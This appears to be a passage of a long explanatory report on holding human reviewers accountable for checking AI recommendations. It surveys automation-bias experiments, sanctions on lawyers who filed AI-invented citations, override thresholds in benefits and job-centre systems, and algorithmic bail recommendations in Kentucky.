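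Checking the documents raises accuracy by two percentage points over never overriding, but it takes the reviewer time. If the office rewards only accuracy, a sensible reviewer may settle for 95% and do no work, so outcome accountability would reward rubber-stamping. The office could instead report errors corrected minus errors introduced, which would give a reviewer who always agrees a score of zero instead of 95%. Reviewers would rank the same, but managers would not mistake constant agreement for diligence.

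The gap between machine and reviewer may be wider in medicine. King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed up to 85% of difficult published cases. This was more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians, who therefore diagnosed about 21% or fewer correctly.

If the doctor's and the AI's mistakes were unrelated, the AI would be right in more than 95% of the cases where only one of them was. A hospital that judged its doctors purely by results on such cases would give most of them an incentive to accept the AI's diagnosis. But a doctor at the bedside can notice things that nobody entered in the record, and overriding the AI could be worthwhile when that is why they disagree.

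People do not seem good at picking such cases when they have no extra information. In Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe an experiment in which 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, predicted people's maths test results from short profiles. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other humans. The researchers had picked human estimates that almost exactly matched the model's, and told the students that both sources were equally accurate.

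When students had to accept the model's estimate unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust it raised this by 7 percentage points, and they also felt more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and when they did adjust a badly wrong estimate, they tended to change it by less. Their involvement therefore didn't provide the protection against large errors that people expect from human review.

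The loss of accuracy was not statistically significant for the predictions that started from the model's estimate. The students also had only a short profile, which gave them little basis for recognising a large error. A caseworker with a bank statement is much better placed to recognise one. The experiment is a reason to be cautious about asking people to improve on a model when they see only the summary it used.

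### Blame for a reasonable decision

A reviewer who sensibly defers to a better system will still be wrong sometimes. In the example of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who always defers approves 50 errors, 40 of them in cases where their own first judgement was correct. An auditor who opens one of those 40 files will see that the reviewer had the right answer and abandoned it. The 190 cases in which deferring prevented a mistake will attract no attention.

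Outsiders may judge such a reviewer harshly. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants held a supervisor more responsible for wrongdoing by an AI system or robot, and more deserving of punishment, when the system was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. That is reasonable if the supervisor could have stopped the wrongdoing, but people may give too little weight to whether the supervisor could. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* concerns people who blame drivers for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided.

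This apparently conflicting result comes from a different comparison than the experiments described earlier, in which people held a decision-maker less responsible if an AI system had contributed to a biased decision. An AI system may reduce the blame on a human who was already making the decision, but a human supervisor added to an AI system gives people someone to blame. A reviewer might expect either reaction, depending on whether the audience sees the decision as the reviewer's or the machine's.

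An office can reduce unfair blame by judging reviewers on many decisions instead of one bad case. It can also ask what the reviewer could have known at the time, but then it is partly judging the process again. This is another argument for mixed accountability, especially where someone could lose their job over a single mistake.

### Fining lawyers for invented cases

Courts provide the most public example of people answering for AI mistakes they failed to catch. A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its contents, whichever tool drafted it. If an AI system invents a legal precedent, the opposing lawyer or the judge can look it up and find that it doesn't exist. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

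Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with such material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025, with about 90% of the decisions from that year. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

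Most of the lawyers lose little money. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in the database on 12 October 2026. Only 158 recorded a payment of more than a dollar, the median of those payments was $3,000, and 116 entries recorded a professional sanction. Among the 20 entries involving lawyers that Charlotin lists for 20 to 29 May 2026, two record a fine. Five are orders to explain what happened, which could lead to penalties later, and others record warnings, reprimands or no penalty.

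A few lawyers pay heavily, and the largest sum in Vaquill AI's count was about $110,000. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations.

Whether such penalties give a lawyer enough reason to check depends on how likely they are. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting tasks. GPT-5.1, which newer models have since replaced, invented 6.57% of its citations. If the errors are independent, a brief with ten citations has about a 49% chance of including at least one invented case at that rate. Looking up every citation would catch nearly all the invented ones.

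If one in 50 briefs with an invented case led to a $3,000 fine, checking would save the lawyer about $29 per brief on average (0.49 × 0.02 × $3,000). Half an hour of a lawyer's time usually costs more than that. Raising either the chance of a fine to one in five or the fine to $30,000 would increase the saving to about $290. The true chance of a fine is unknown because nobody knows how many invented citations go unnoticed. Lawyers also risk losing the case, the client and their reputation, which may worry them more than the fine.

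A severe penalty also doesn't deter people who don't think it applies to them. In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court fined Stephen Aarons $5,000, held him in contempt and said it would refer him for discipline, because his brief in a murder appeal contained testimony from witnesses ChatGPT had invented. Aarons told Reuters he had not understood how much AI could make up facts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. One of the judges had told him the problem was "an above-the-fold story every single day".

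Lack of time may matter as much as lack of knowledge. Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. This partly reflects how many American lawyers work in small firms, but Pfefferkorn also points to heavy caseloads and a lack of support staff. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, one of them in four cases within 30 days. Repeat cases so close together are weak evidence about deterrence, since the lawyer may have filed the later briefs before any penalty for the first.

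When judges punish lawyers for a bad result, they also consider how honest the lawyer was afterwards, and may consider how much control the lawyer had. In a 2026 case, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware magistrate judge found three lawyers in breach of professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway.

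The growth from 712 decisions to 2,334 in eleven months may not mean that sanctions don't work, because the number of filings that could contain an AI error has also grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. That estimate is uncertain, because one AI detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings. Still, if AI-assisted filings tripled, for example, while cases of invented citations doubled, the number of such cases per AI-assisted filing would have fallen by a third. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to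 look for invented citations, so they probably catch a larger share.

The count has started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. This doesn't show that sanctions work either, since Charlotin mainly credits better AI tools. The recent figures may also rise as he finds older decisions, because the four quarters and the 712 earlier cases add up to about 230 fewer than his total.

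Some of the mistakes may simply have become harder to see. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or misstatements of the law. To isolate the effect of sanctions, researchers would need to know what share of AI-assisted filings contain errors, and compare courts that fine lawyers with courts that only warn them.

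An invented case is about the easiest AI mistake to punish, because anyone can confirm in a minute that it doesn't exist. Hicks points out that a free search tool can catch an invented case, but only a careful reader will notice that a real case doesn't support the argument. A lawyer who fears a fine could run every citation through the tool and still file a brief that misstates the law. The caseworker's mistake is even harder to expose, because no opposing lawyer is checking the bank statement for the back payment. Unless the woman appeals, the caseworker may never have a bad result to answer for.

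## Experiments that made people answerable for checking automated advice

Most of the evidence on process and outcome accountability comes from studies in which people received no automated advice. In a smaller set of experiments, researchers gave people automated advice that was sometimes wrong and held some of them accountable for how they used it. These experiments are closer to the situation in the benefits office, and their results are mixed.

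### Pilots and students in simulated cockpits

The earliest work comes from aviation in the 1990s, when computers were taking over tasks such as calculating fuel use and diagnosing faults. In one experiment, professional pilots flew simulated flights on which trusting the automation could cause omission and commission errors. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on performance.

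The researchers then compared the pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Those who felt answerable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports a similar pattern in two groups of people using a simulated cockpit. The people who resisted automation bias were those who saw themselves as accountable.

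The pilots' answers do not show that feeling accountable made them check. A conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check the instruments, without either causing the other. A pilot who has just spent a whole flight checking may also be more likely to say they felt accountable. And because the researchers made this comparison after the experiment, without having planned it, the result is more likely to be due to chance than that of a planned comparison. The researchers could control only which pilots were held accountable, and that made no clear difference. Employers can also hold people accountable but cannot directly make them feel accountable.

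When the pilots explained their decisions, they were also likely to remember seeing signs that they would have expected but that were not there. A caseworker could make the same sincere mistake in telling an auditor that a bank statement showed regular monthly pay, and the auditor would not discover it from the explanation alone.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported a clearer benefit in 2000. According to Cummings, accountable participants in their simulated flights had to justify both their strategies and their results, so the study tested mixed accountability. These participants made fewer omission and commission errors and performed better overall. According to *Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023), they also checked the automation's recommendations more.

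The benefit may have depended on what people had to answer for. Kupfer and colleagues attribute it to accountability for overall performance or for accurate decisions, and neither they nor Cummings mentions a benefit from accountability for anything else. If people put their effort into what they expect to be asked about, then asking them about something else in a flight simulation, such as how steadily they steer, should do little to make them check automated advice.

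A smaller experiment suggests that accountability can help when an automated aid is often wrong. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

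However, students could make fewer errors without checking more. If an aid is wrong four times in ten, a student could avoid many of its mistakes by ignoring it. Ignoring the benefits system would be a much worse strategy, because it is wrong in only one of every twenty decisions.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only these two published experiments, from 2000 and 2017, on accountability in people working with automation. Wilkins reports that in both, a researcher was present during the task as an authority figure. A caseworker usually works without a supervisor in the room, so the experiments may show more benefit than an office could expect. But they may also understate the benefit. Kupfer and colleagues note that people in experiments expect to be evaluated anyway, so a comparison group meant to answer to nobody may still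 feel accountable.

Wilkins tested whether accountability works when nobody is watching. Forty people played a computer simulation in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, while the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The people expecting an interview shared more. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which appears to report the same experiment, adds that they took longer to decide and scored worse, while their AI partners scored better.

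Expecting an interview can therefore change how people treat a machine, even without an authority figure present. But these players were cooperating with the machine, not checking its advice, and the extra time did not improve their own scores. They also felt no better prepared than the other players to justify their decisions.

### Choosing job applicants from a dashboard

Kupfer and colleagues compared accountability with a simple warning about errors. Their 93 participants, mostly psychology students, played recruiters filling two management jobs. For each job, they picked five of ten applicants using a dashboard that scored each applicant's suitability.

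The researchers planted three mistakes in the scores for each job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who did not meet an essential requirement, and underrated a third because it did not recognise the applicant's academic title. Participants could discover these mistakes only by opening the applicants' profiles. Software recorded participants' clicks, the pages they opened and the time they spent, so the experiment measured checking directly, which few of the other experiments did.

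One group of participants read only a basic description of the dashboard. A second group also read that an AI had calculated the scores, that similar systems make errors, and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. The third group read the basic description plus a notice that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

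The warning had some effect. For the first job, participants who had read it opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed applicant information, compared with 8.3 in the basic group. The accountable group opened 10.5, not significantly more than the basic group. The confidence interval for that difference runs from about four fewer pages to eight more, so the experiment is too small to rule out a useful effect of accountability.

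Neither instruction led to significantly better choices. The basic group picked an average of 4.10 of the five best applicants for the first job, the accountable group 4.16 and the warned group 4.39. For the second job, the basic group did best, with 4.46. These scores were close to the maximum of five, which left little room for improvement.

Even the effect on checking was inconsistent. The warned group's increase was significant on only one of nine measures for the first job and three of nine for the second. Those three all concerned transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, which did not reveal the planted mistakes. Kupfer and colleagues describe a tendency towards more checking on every measure, but their figures show that the warned group spent less time than the basic group on the applicants' main profile pages for both jobs.

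The warning also told participants how the AI worked, which the other groups did not learn, so the extra checking may have come partly from that knowledge. The researchers excluded four people who had finished both tasks unusually quickly. This is a common way to remove careless participants, but they may be the people of most interest in a study of rubber-stamping.

Accountable reviewers' self-reports may be unreliable. The accountable group agreed more strongly than the others that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under data protection law, but the software recorded no significant increase in their checking. Only this group had read about the law, so their answers may partly reflect whether they remembered the instructions. The warned group rated their own decisions at 4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.72 in the basic group, although their choices were not significantly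 better.

Kupfer and colleagues suggest that accountability failed because people do better when they answer for their process than when they answer for the outcome. That explanation does not fit well, because participants expected questions about their reasoning, which is part of the process. A more likely weakness is that the instructions left out who would ask the questions and what would follow from a poor answer. A student could reasonably have expected just another questionnaire. Many offices give their staff a similar notice, so the result is relevant to them, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when a supervisor will open the file and ask about it.

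*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a more recent review, describes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems from the American law school admission test and estimated numbers from images. The experiment compared a permanent warning about relying on AI with highlighting the words the AI was unsure of, and with giving advice that only implied the answer. The review concludes that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behaviour. Making advice harder to use can reduce how much people rely on it without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

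### Radiologists and the patient's file

One experiment varied what a later audience could see. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions, at least a month apart, and said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists worked without AI on the first occasion. On the other three, they saw results they believed came from AI programs. The researchers had in fact made up these results, and had deliberately made 12 of the 90 wrong.

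The radiologists were told before one session that the AI's results would stay in the patients' files, and before another that the results would be deleted. In the last session, the results would again stay on file, and the supposed AI also drew a box around anything it flagged as suspicious. The table shows how often the radiologists made mistakes on the 12 X-rays where the AI was wrong. It leaves out one radiologist who had guessed that the experiment might be about their own behaviour.

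| What the radiologists saw | Cancers missed when the AI wrongly reported "normal" | Scans recommended for healthy lungs when the AI wrongly reported "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI result | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result, to be deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result, kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result, kept on file, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results caused the radiologists to make many mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. They seem to have made slightly more of these mistakes when the AI's result was kept on file than when it was deleted. The difference was statistically significant for unnecessary scans but not for missed cancers.

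The researchers suggest that agreeing with the AI feels safer when its answer is on record. If a radiologist overrules an AI that reported a tumour, and the patient has one, anyone who opens the file can see that the radiologist ignored a correct warning. Without the AI's result, the file shows only an ordinary missed diagnosis. Recording the AI's advice can therefore make it riskier to disagree without making agreement harder to defend.

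The size of the effect is uncertain because it rests on few readings. In each session, five radiologists each read eight X-rays on which the AI gave a false alarm, for a total of 40 readings. The gap between 80.5% and 86.0% is about two of those readings. The radiologists also knew they were taking part in research, where no patient could sue them over a mistake. The researchers think the effect would be larger in a real hospital, which is plausible but untested.

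These radiologists missed about ten times as many cancers when the AI wrongly reported "normal", even though they were accountable for their accuracy. To encourage effort, the researchers had told them that two people, one of them a senior radiologist, would compare their performance with that of their colleagues. Because all the radiologists expected this comparison, the experiment cannot show whether they would have done even worse without it.

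Despite this result, an office has a reason to keep its AI system's recommendations. Deleting them would remove some of the pressure to agree, but an auditor needs them to find out whether reviewers follow the system when it is wrong.

### Checking figures from company reports

These older experiments used cockpit aids, scripted dashboards or made-up scan results. In a more recent one, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 paid online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a figure to accept or mark as incorrect. The researchers wrote the wrong figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes language models had made on similar tasks.

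Beck and colleagues varied three things. The first three figures were either all right or all wrong. Some participants who rejected a figure had to type in the correct one, while others only had to click "incorrect". Half the participants learned beforehand that the most accurate 10% would receive a bonus of £0.75, on top of the £1.95 everyone received.

The bonus, a pure form of outcome accountability, made no meaningful difference. Someone with an average chance of winning could expect to gain only 7.5 pence, which is little reason to check more. Beck and colleagues suggest another explanation, that participants were already doing their best and the task was hard. They caught 82% of the figures with a misspelt number and about 77% of those copied from the wrong part of the table. When spotting the mistake required understanding the rules for reporting emissions, which higher stakes would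 not have taught them, they caught only 31%.

Having to type in the correct figure made people accept more of the AI's wrong figures. The abstract of the Harvard Data Science Review version, also called *Bias in the Loop*, presents this as one of the two main findings. But these participants also rejected fewer of the correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), though the accuracy difference disappears in the researchers' statistical model. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to overrule the AI without making them worse at judging when it was wrong.

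Those accuracy scores are less impressive than they look. They cover the last seven tables, in which four of the AI's figures were wrong, so someone would have scored 57% by rejecting every figure and 43% by accepting every one.

Participants who had just seen three wrong figures in a row checked later figures no better than participants who had seen three correct ones. Being shown errors may not be enough to make people more careful, at least if they don't notice them.

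People's existing attitude to AI was the best predictor of their accuracy. About 1,200 participants had answered a survey about their attitudes a week earlier. Those with a more negative view of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The survey does not show that scepticism caused the better results, so it does not establish that hiring sceptics as reviewers would improve accuracy.

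Time spent was a poor measure of scrutiny, as in the circuit-board experiment. Participants averaged 54 seconds on tables where the AI was wrong and 55 seconds on tables where it was right. They also spent as long on tables they judged correctly as on tables they misjudged.

Other incentives may work better than Beck's bonus. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that people rely too much on AI partly because their usual incentives are wrong. In its experiment, new incentives significantly reduced overreliance and improved the joint performance of people and AI. This result fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a reviewer rewarded only for accuracy does well by always agreeing with an accurate system. That arithmetic does not explain why Beck's bonus failed, because the AI in Beck's experiment was wrong so often that agreeing with it would not have won anyone a prize. An incentive also differs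 from accountability to someone who may ask for reasons.

An ongoing trial will test responsibility for an AI's errors more directly. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, plan to have about 400 people forecast product demand, most of them with an AI tool. Some participants learn that they are responsible for the tool's errors, while others learn that a separate analytics team is responsible for monitoring and correcting it. The researchers also vary what they tell participants about the tool's reliability.

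A second experiment of the same size will split accountability into three parts: who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output. The results could help an office decide whether to spend money on audits or on a better way to reject a recommendation. The experiment is due to end in December 2027.

The study mainly measures how much weight people give to the AI's advice, but also how accurate their forecasts are. If responsible participants give the advice less weight and forecast better, they have probably learned to rely on it more selectively, but if their forecasts don't improve, they may only be protecting themselves from blame. Neither measure shows whether anyone looked at the product data before accepting a forecast.

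The table sets the experiments side by side.

| Who answered | For what | To whom | What the researchers measured | Effect of accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional pilots in the 1990s | Their performance with the automation | The researchers | Checking and errors | None significant |
| Participants in the 2000 flight experiment | Strategies and results | A researcher who was present | Checking and errors | More checking and fewer errors |
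| Students in Shah and Bliss | Their performance | A researcher who was present | Errors | No extra errors with the worse aid |
| Students in Kupfer and colleagues | The decision and their reasons | Unspecified | Checking and correct choices | None significant |
| Radiologists | Decisions that others could compare with the AI's | Anyone who later opened the file | Errors | Slightly more deference to wrong results |
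| Online workers in Beck and colleagues | Accuracy | Researchers who paid a bonus | Accuracy and time | None |
| Online workers in Dharanikota and Ilango | The AI's errors | Unspecified | Reliance and accuracy | Trial still running |

Accountability reduced errors in only two of the six completed experiments, both with a researcher present, and may have done harm in one of the others. The experiments differ too much to judge accountability by counting successes, but the table suggests that announcing it is not enough. Participants in the successful flight experiment knew they would have to justify themselves to someone, whereas Kupfer's students read a notice.

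### Would professionals do better?

Many of these participants were students earning course credit or online workers paid a few pounds. People who care little about a task may well accept any automated suggestion, so the experiments could make automation bias look more common than it is among people with careers and clients to protect.

Lack of pay does not seem to be the main problem. Skitka's students also worked for course credit, but those without an automated aid watched the gauges closely. Students with the aid were less vigilant, yet reported just as much effort.

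Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists were right almost 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right, but less than 20% of the time when it was wrong (Radiological Society of North America [RSNA], 2023). Among radiologists with an average of more than 15 years of experience, accuracy fell from 82% when the AI was right to 45.5% when it was wrong. A study that used only beginners would have exaggerated the effect.

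*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found that even studies with a similar degree of automation reached different conclusions about whether experts show automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche also criticise researchers for testing systems too rarely on their intended users.

Laboratory experiments may also understate the problem because they remove distractions. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. Kupfer's students had up to ten minutes for each job and no other tasks. A recruiter who has 200 applications to review while answering calls might open far fewer profiles.

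Experiments on students may also make accountability look more useful than it is. A student in a flight simulator normally answers to nobody for missing a gauge, so an experimenter who asks for reasons adds accountability that wasn't there before. Professional pilots already answer to an employer, a regulator and their passengers. That could explain why imposed accountability did not significantly change the pilots' performance, although this is only a guess. If it is right, adding more accountability would help least where reviewers already have a professional duty to check, and it might help more in an office where no one has ever asked a caseworker about an approval.

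### Combinations that remain untested

The most promising idea from Tetlock's research is to make people answer to an audience whose views they do not know. None of these experiments tested this idea on people checking a machine's advice. To do so, researchers would have to tell some reviewers that the audience favours the AI, tell others that it distrusts the AI, and tell the rest nothing about its views.

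The experiments also did not compare process accountability with outcome accountability. In the 2000 flight experiment, participants were accountable for both at once, so either could have produced the benefit. None of the experiments varied whether people learned they were accountable before or after seeing the AI's recommendation, although the evidence on first impressions and commitment suggests that the timing matters.

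Wilkins points out two more unanswered questions. One is whether accountability can direct people's attention to a chosen part of a task, such as the bank statement, when they cannot check everything. The other is how long the effects of accountability last. A caseworker who checks carefully in the week after an announcement might be approving everything again by the end of the year.

The AI systems in these experiments were also much simpler than current ones, and gave participants a score, a label or a number. A caseworker today may get a fluent explanation of why a claimant's income is too high and be able to ask follow-up questions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes research in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong, while links to sources and visible contradictions were associated with less reliance on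 wrong answers. A persuasive explanation could also give accountable reviewers a ready-made justification to offer an auditor, but none of the accountability experiments tested this.

A good experiment would use real reviewers and vary whom they answer to and what they answer for. It would record which documents they open, and how often they override the system when it is wrong and when it is right. It would also need to be large. If reviewers currently catch 60% of wrong decisions and accountability raises this to 70%, researchers would need about 350 wrong decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, that means about 7,000 files per group.

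Ten caseworkers who each handle twenty files a day would get through 7,000 files in seven weeks. Differences between caseworkers would increase the number of files needed, perhaps considerably. Someone would also have to establish the right answer for all 14,000 files in the two groups without relying on the AI or the reviewers, which would be harder.

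## Who has to give reasons: the reviewer who agrees or the one who overrides

Most of these experiments held people accountable whichever way they decided, but many workplaces ask for reasons only from the person who disagrees with the machine. In the benefits office, a caseworker who accepts the refusal might click "approve" and open the next file, while one who has noticed the back payment and clicks "reject" would have to give a reason.

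A rule that requires reasons only for overrides discourages caseworkers from overruling the system on a whim, and their explanations show developers where the system goes wrong. But the rule also makes agreement the quicker choice on every file.

The UK Home Office has a rule like this for officials who use IPIC, an algorithm that recommends migrants for immigration decisions or enforcement action. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, which draws on documents the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The Home Office says, in a document from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for either choice.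 Both accounts can be true, because officials can be free to reject a recommendation even if doing so takes more work.

### When an override is worth the trouble

Suppose a caseworker cares only about blame and effort, and thinks the system's recommendation is wrong with probability *p*. Approving a wrong recommendation brings blame *A*, overriding a correct one brings blame *O*, and writing a justification costs *c*. Overriding is the better choice when

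*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *O* + *c*,

which is the same as

*p* > (*O* + *c*) ÷ (*O* + *A*).

Suppose a wrong override brings blame of 3, a wrong approval brings blame of 1, and the effort of justifying an override counts as 0.2 on the same scale. The threshold for overriding is then 3.2 ÷ 4, or 0.8, so a caseworker who is 70% sure that the refusal is wrong still approves it. With equal blame and no extra writing, the threshold would be 0.5, and the same caseworker would override the refusal because that seemed more likely to be right.

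The higher threshold also gives caseworkers less reason to check. If the bank statement could make a caseworker at most 70% sure of a mistake, opening it can't change their decision. When the system is wrong in 5% of cases, evidence has to be 19 times as common with wrong recommendations as with correct ones to make a caseworker 50% sure of a mistake. To make them 80% sure, it has to be 76 times as common.

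In this example, unequal blame matters much more than having to write a justification, since abolishing that requirement lowers the threshold only from 0.8 to 0.75. But the requirement becomes decisive if a wrong approval brings little blame. Suppose only one wrong approval in twenty is ever discovered, so the average blame falls from 1 to 0.05. Writing the justification is then a greater burden for the caseworker than the blame they could expect for approving, so they would approve even a refusal they knew to be wrong. Real caseworkers also care about claimants, which should make them readier to override than the example implies.

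The right threshold for overturning a decision depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so it is not always 0.5. If wrongly refusing help with the rent does three times as much harm as wrongly granting it, the office should want caseworkers to overturn a refusal once they think there is a 25% chance it is wrong.

### Changing a profile in a Polish job centre

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. About a third got the lowest profile, which excluded them from most forms of help. A counsellor interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the software calculated the profile. The counsellor could change the profile, but had to type a justification and saw a highlighted warning that the system recorded every change.

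Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* cites ministry figures from 2015 showing that counsellors changed the profile in only 0.58% of cases. *Time to Question if We Should*, by Delobelle, Scott and colleagues, gives a matching acceptance rate of 99.4% and adds that staff accepted profiles even when they knew them to be wrong. Nobody knows the true error rate, but if 5% of profiles were wrong, counsellors corrected at most about one in nine of them by changing the profile.

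Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska say the justification was one reason for the low figure, because it took time to write and the ministry could inspect it. Counsellors were also very short of time, with an average of 234 unemployed people each in 2014 and most interviews lasting four minutes or less in 2015. There was no comparison group of counsellors who could change a profile freely, so we can't say how much the justification mattered. Counsellors did know how to change a profile, since 49.3% had done it at least once.

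The low override rate also understates disagreement. The questionnaire's list of obstacles to finding work did not include "homeless". One counsellor told the researchers that she ticked "too much competition" if a person's only problem was having no address. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that some staff adjusted profiles to suit what the unemployed person wanted. A counsellor who wanted a different result could choose different answers without having to justify them in the software.

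A caseworker in the benefits office might do the same by re-entering the back payment as a one-off and running the claim again. The woman would get her money, but the log would show that the caseworker agreed with the system, and the developers would never hear of the mistake. Making overrides burdensome can therefore remove the information that the written reasons were meant to provide.

The experiment with greenhouse gas figures provides better evidence on effort. Participants who had to type in the correct figure to reject the AI's figure rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, as we would expect if the extra effort raised their threshold for rejecting.

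### A recommendation as cover for judges

Blame is harder to isolate than effort, because a recommendation usually gives a reviewer new information as well as an excuse. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied a case in which most of the information was already available. In Kentucky, a court officer phones a judge soon after an arrest, and the judge decides within minutes whether the person must put up money to leave jail. Before June 2011, the officer could tell the judge whether a points-based algorithm rated the person's risk of reoffending or missing court as low, moderate or high. That month, a new law added a recommendation to release people with low or moderate ratings without requiring money.

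In low- and moderate-risk cases, release without money rose by about 15 percentage points, from a baseline of 31%, relative to high-risk cases, for which the law recommended nothing. The algorithm did not change, so judges who had been using its ratings learned nothing new about any defendant. The rise therefore suggests that recommendations affect decisions in ways other than by informing people.

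The law also required judges to consider the ratings, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimates that judges had been using them in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright concludes that the recommendation itself increased release without money bail by 30% to 40% among people just below the high-risk cut-off. Such releases also rose by about 15 percentage points among people with minor charges and no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without a rating.

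Albright's explanation is a threshold model much like the one above. A judge who releases someone without requiring money bail appears to have made a mistake if that person is arrested again. After June 2011, the judge could say that the legislature had recommended the release. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), McLaughlin and Spiess make the same argument in general terms, that a recommendation can change what people prefer to do without changing what they believe.

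The results fit this explanation but do not prove it. Some judges may have complied only because the law showed them what the legislature wanted. It also newly required judges to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, although a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

That duty did not make overrides rare. Judges still required money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it, while Polish counsellors changed fewer than one profile in 170. Saying two words is easier than typing a justification for a ministry to inspect, and judges are more independent than job counsellors. The direction of the override also matters, because Kentucky judges who overrode the recommendation were stricter than it was, and a person who stays in jail can't show that the judge was wrong by behaving well outside it.

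When an algorithm recommends detention, overriding it is the risky choice for a judge. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of reoffending and missed court dates changed little. Accountability to voters made these judges agree with the algorithm more often, but there is little sign that it improved their decisions about whom to release.

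### How jurors treat a doctor who disagreed

Researchers have measured blame more directly in medicine by asking members of the public to act as jurors in an invented lawsuit. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 people. In one of its two cases, a radiologist failed to see bleeding in a patient's brain. When the case didn't mention AI, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient. When an AI had also missed the bleeding, half did, and when the AI had found it, nearly three-quarters did.

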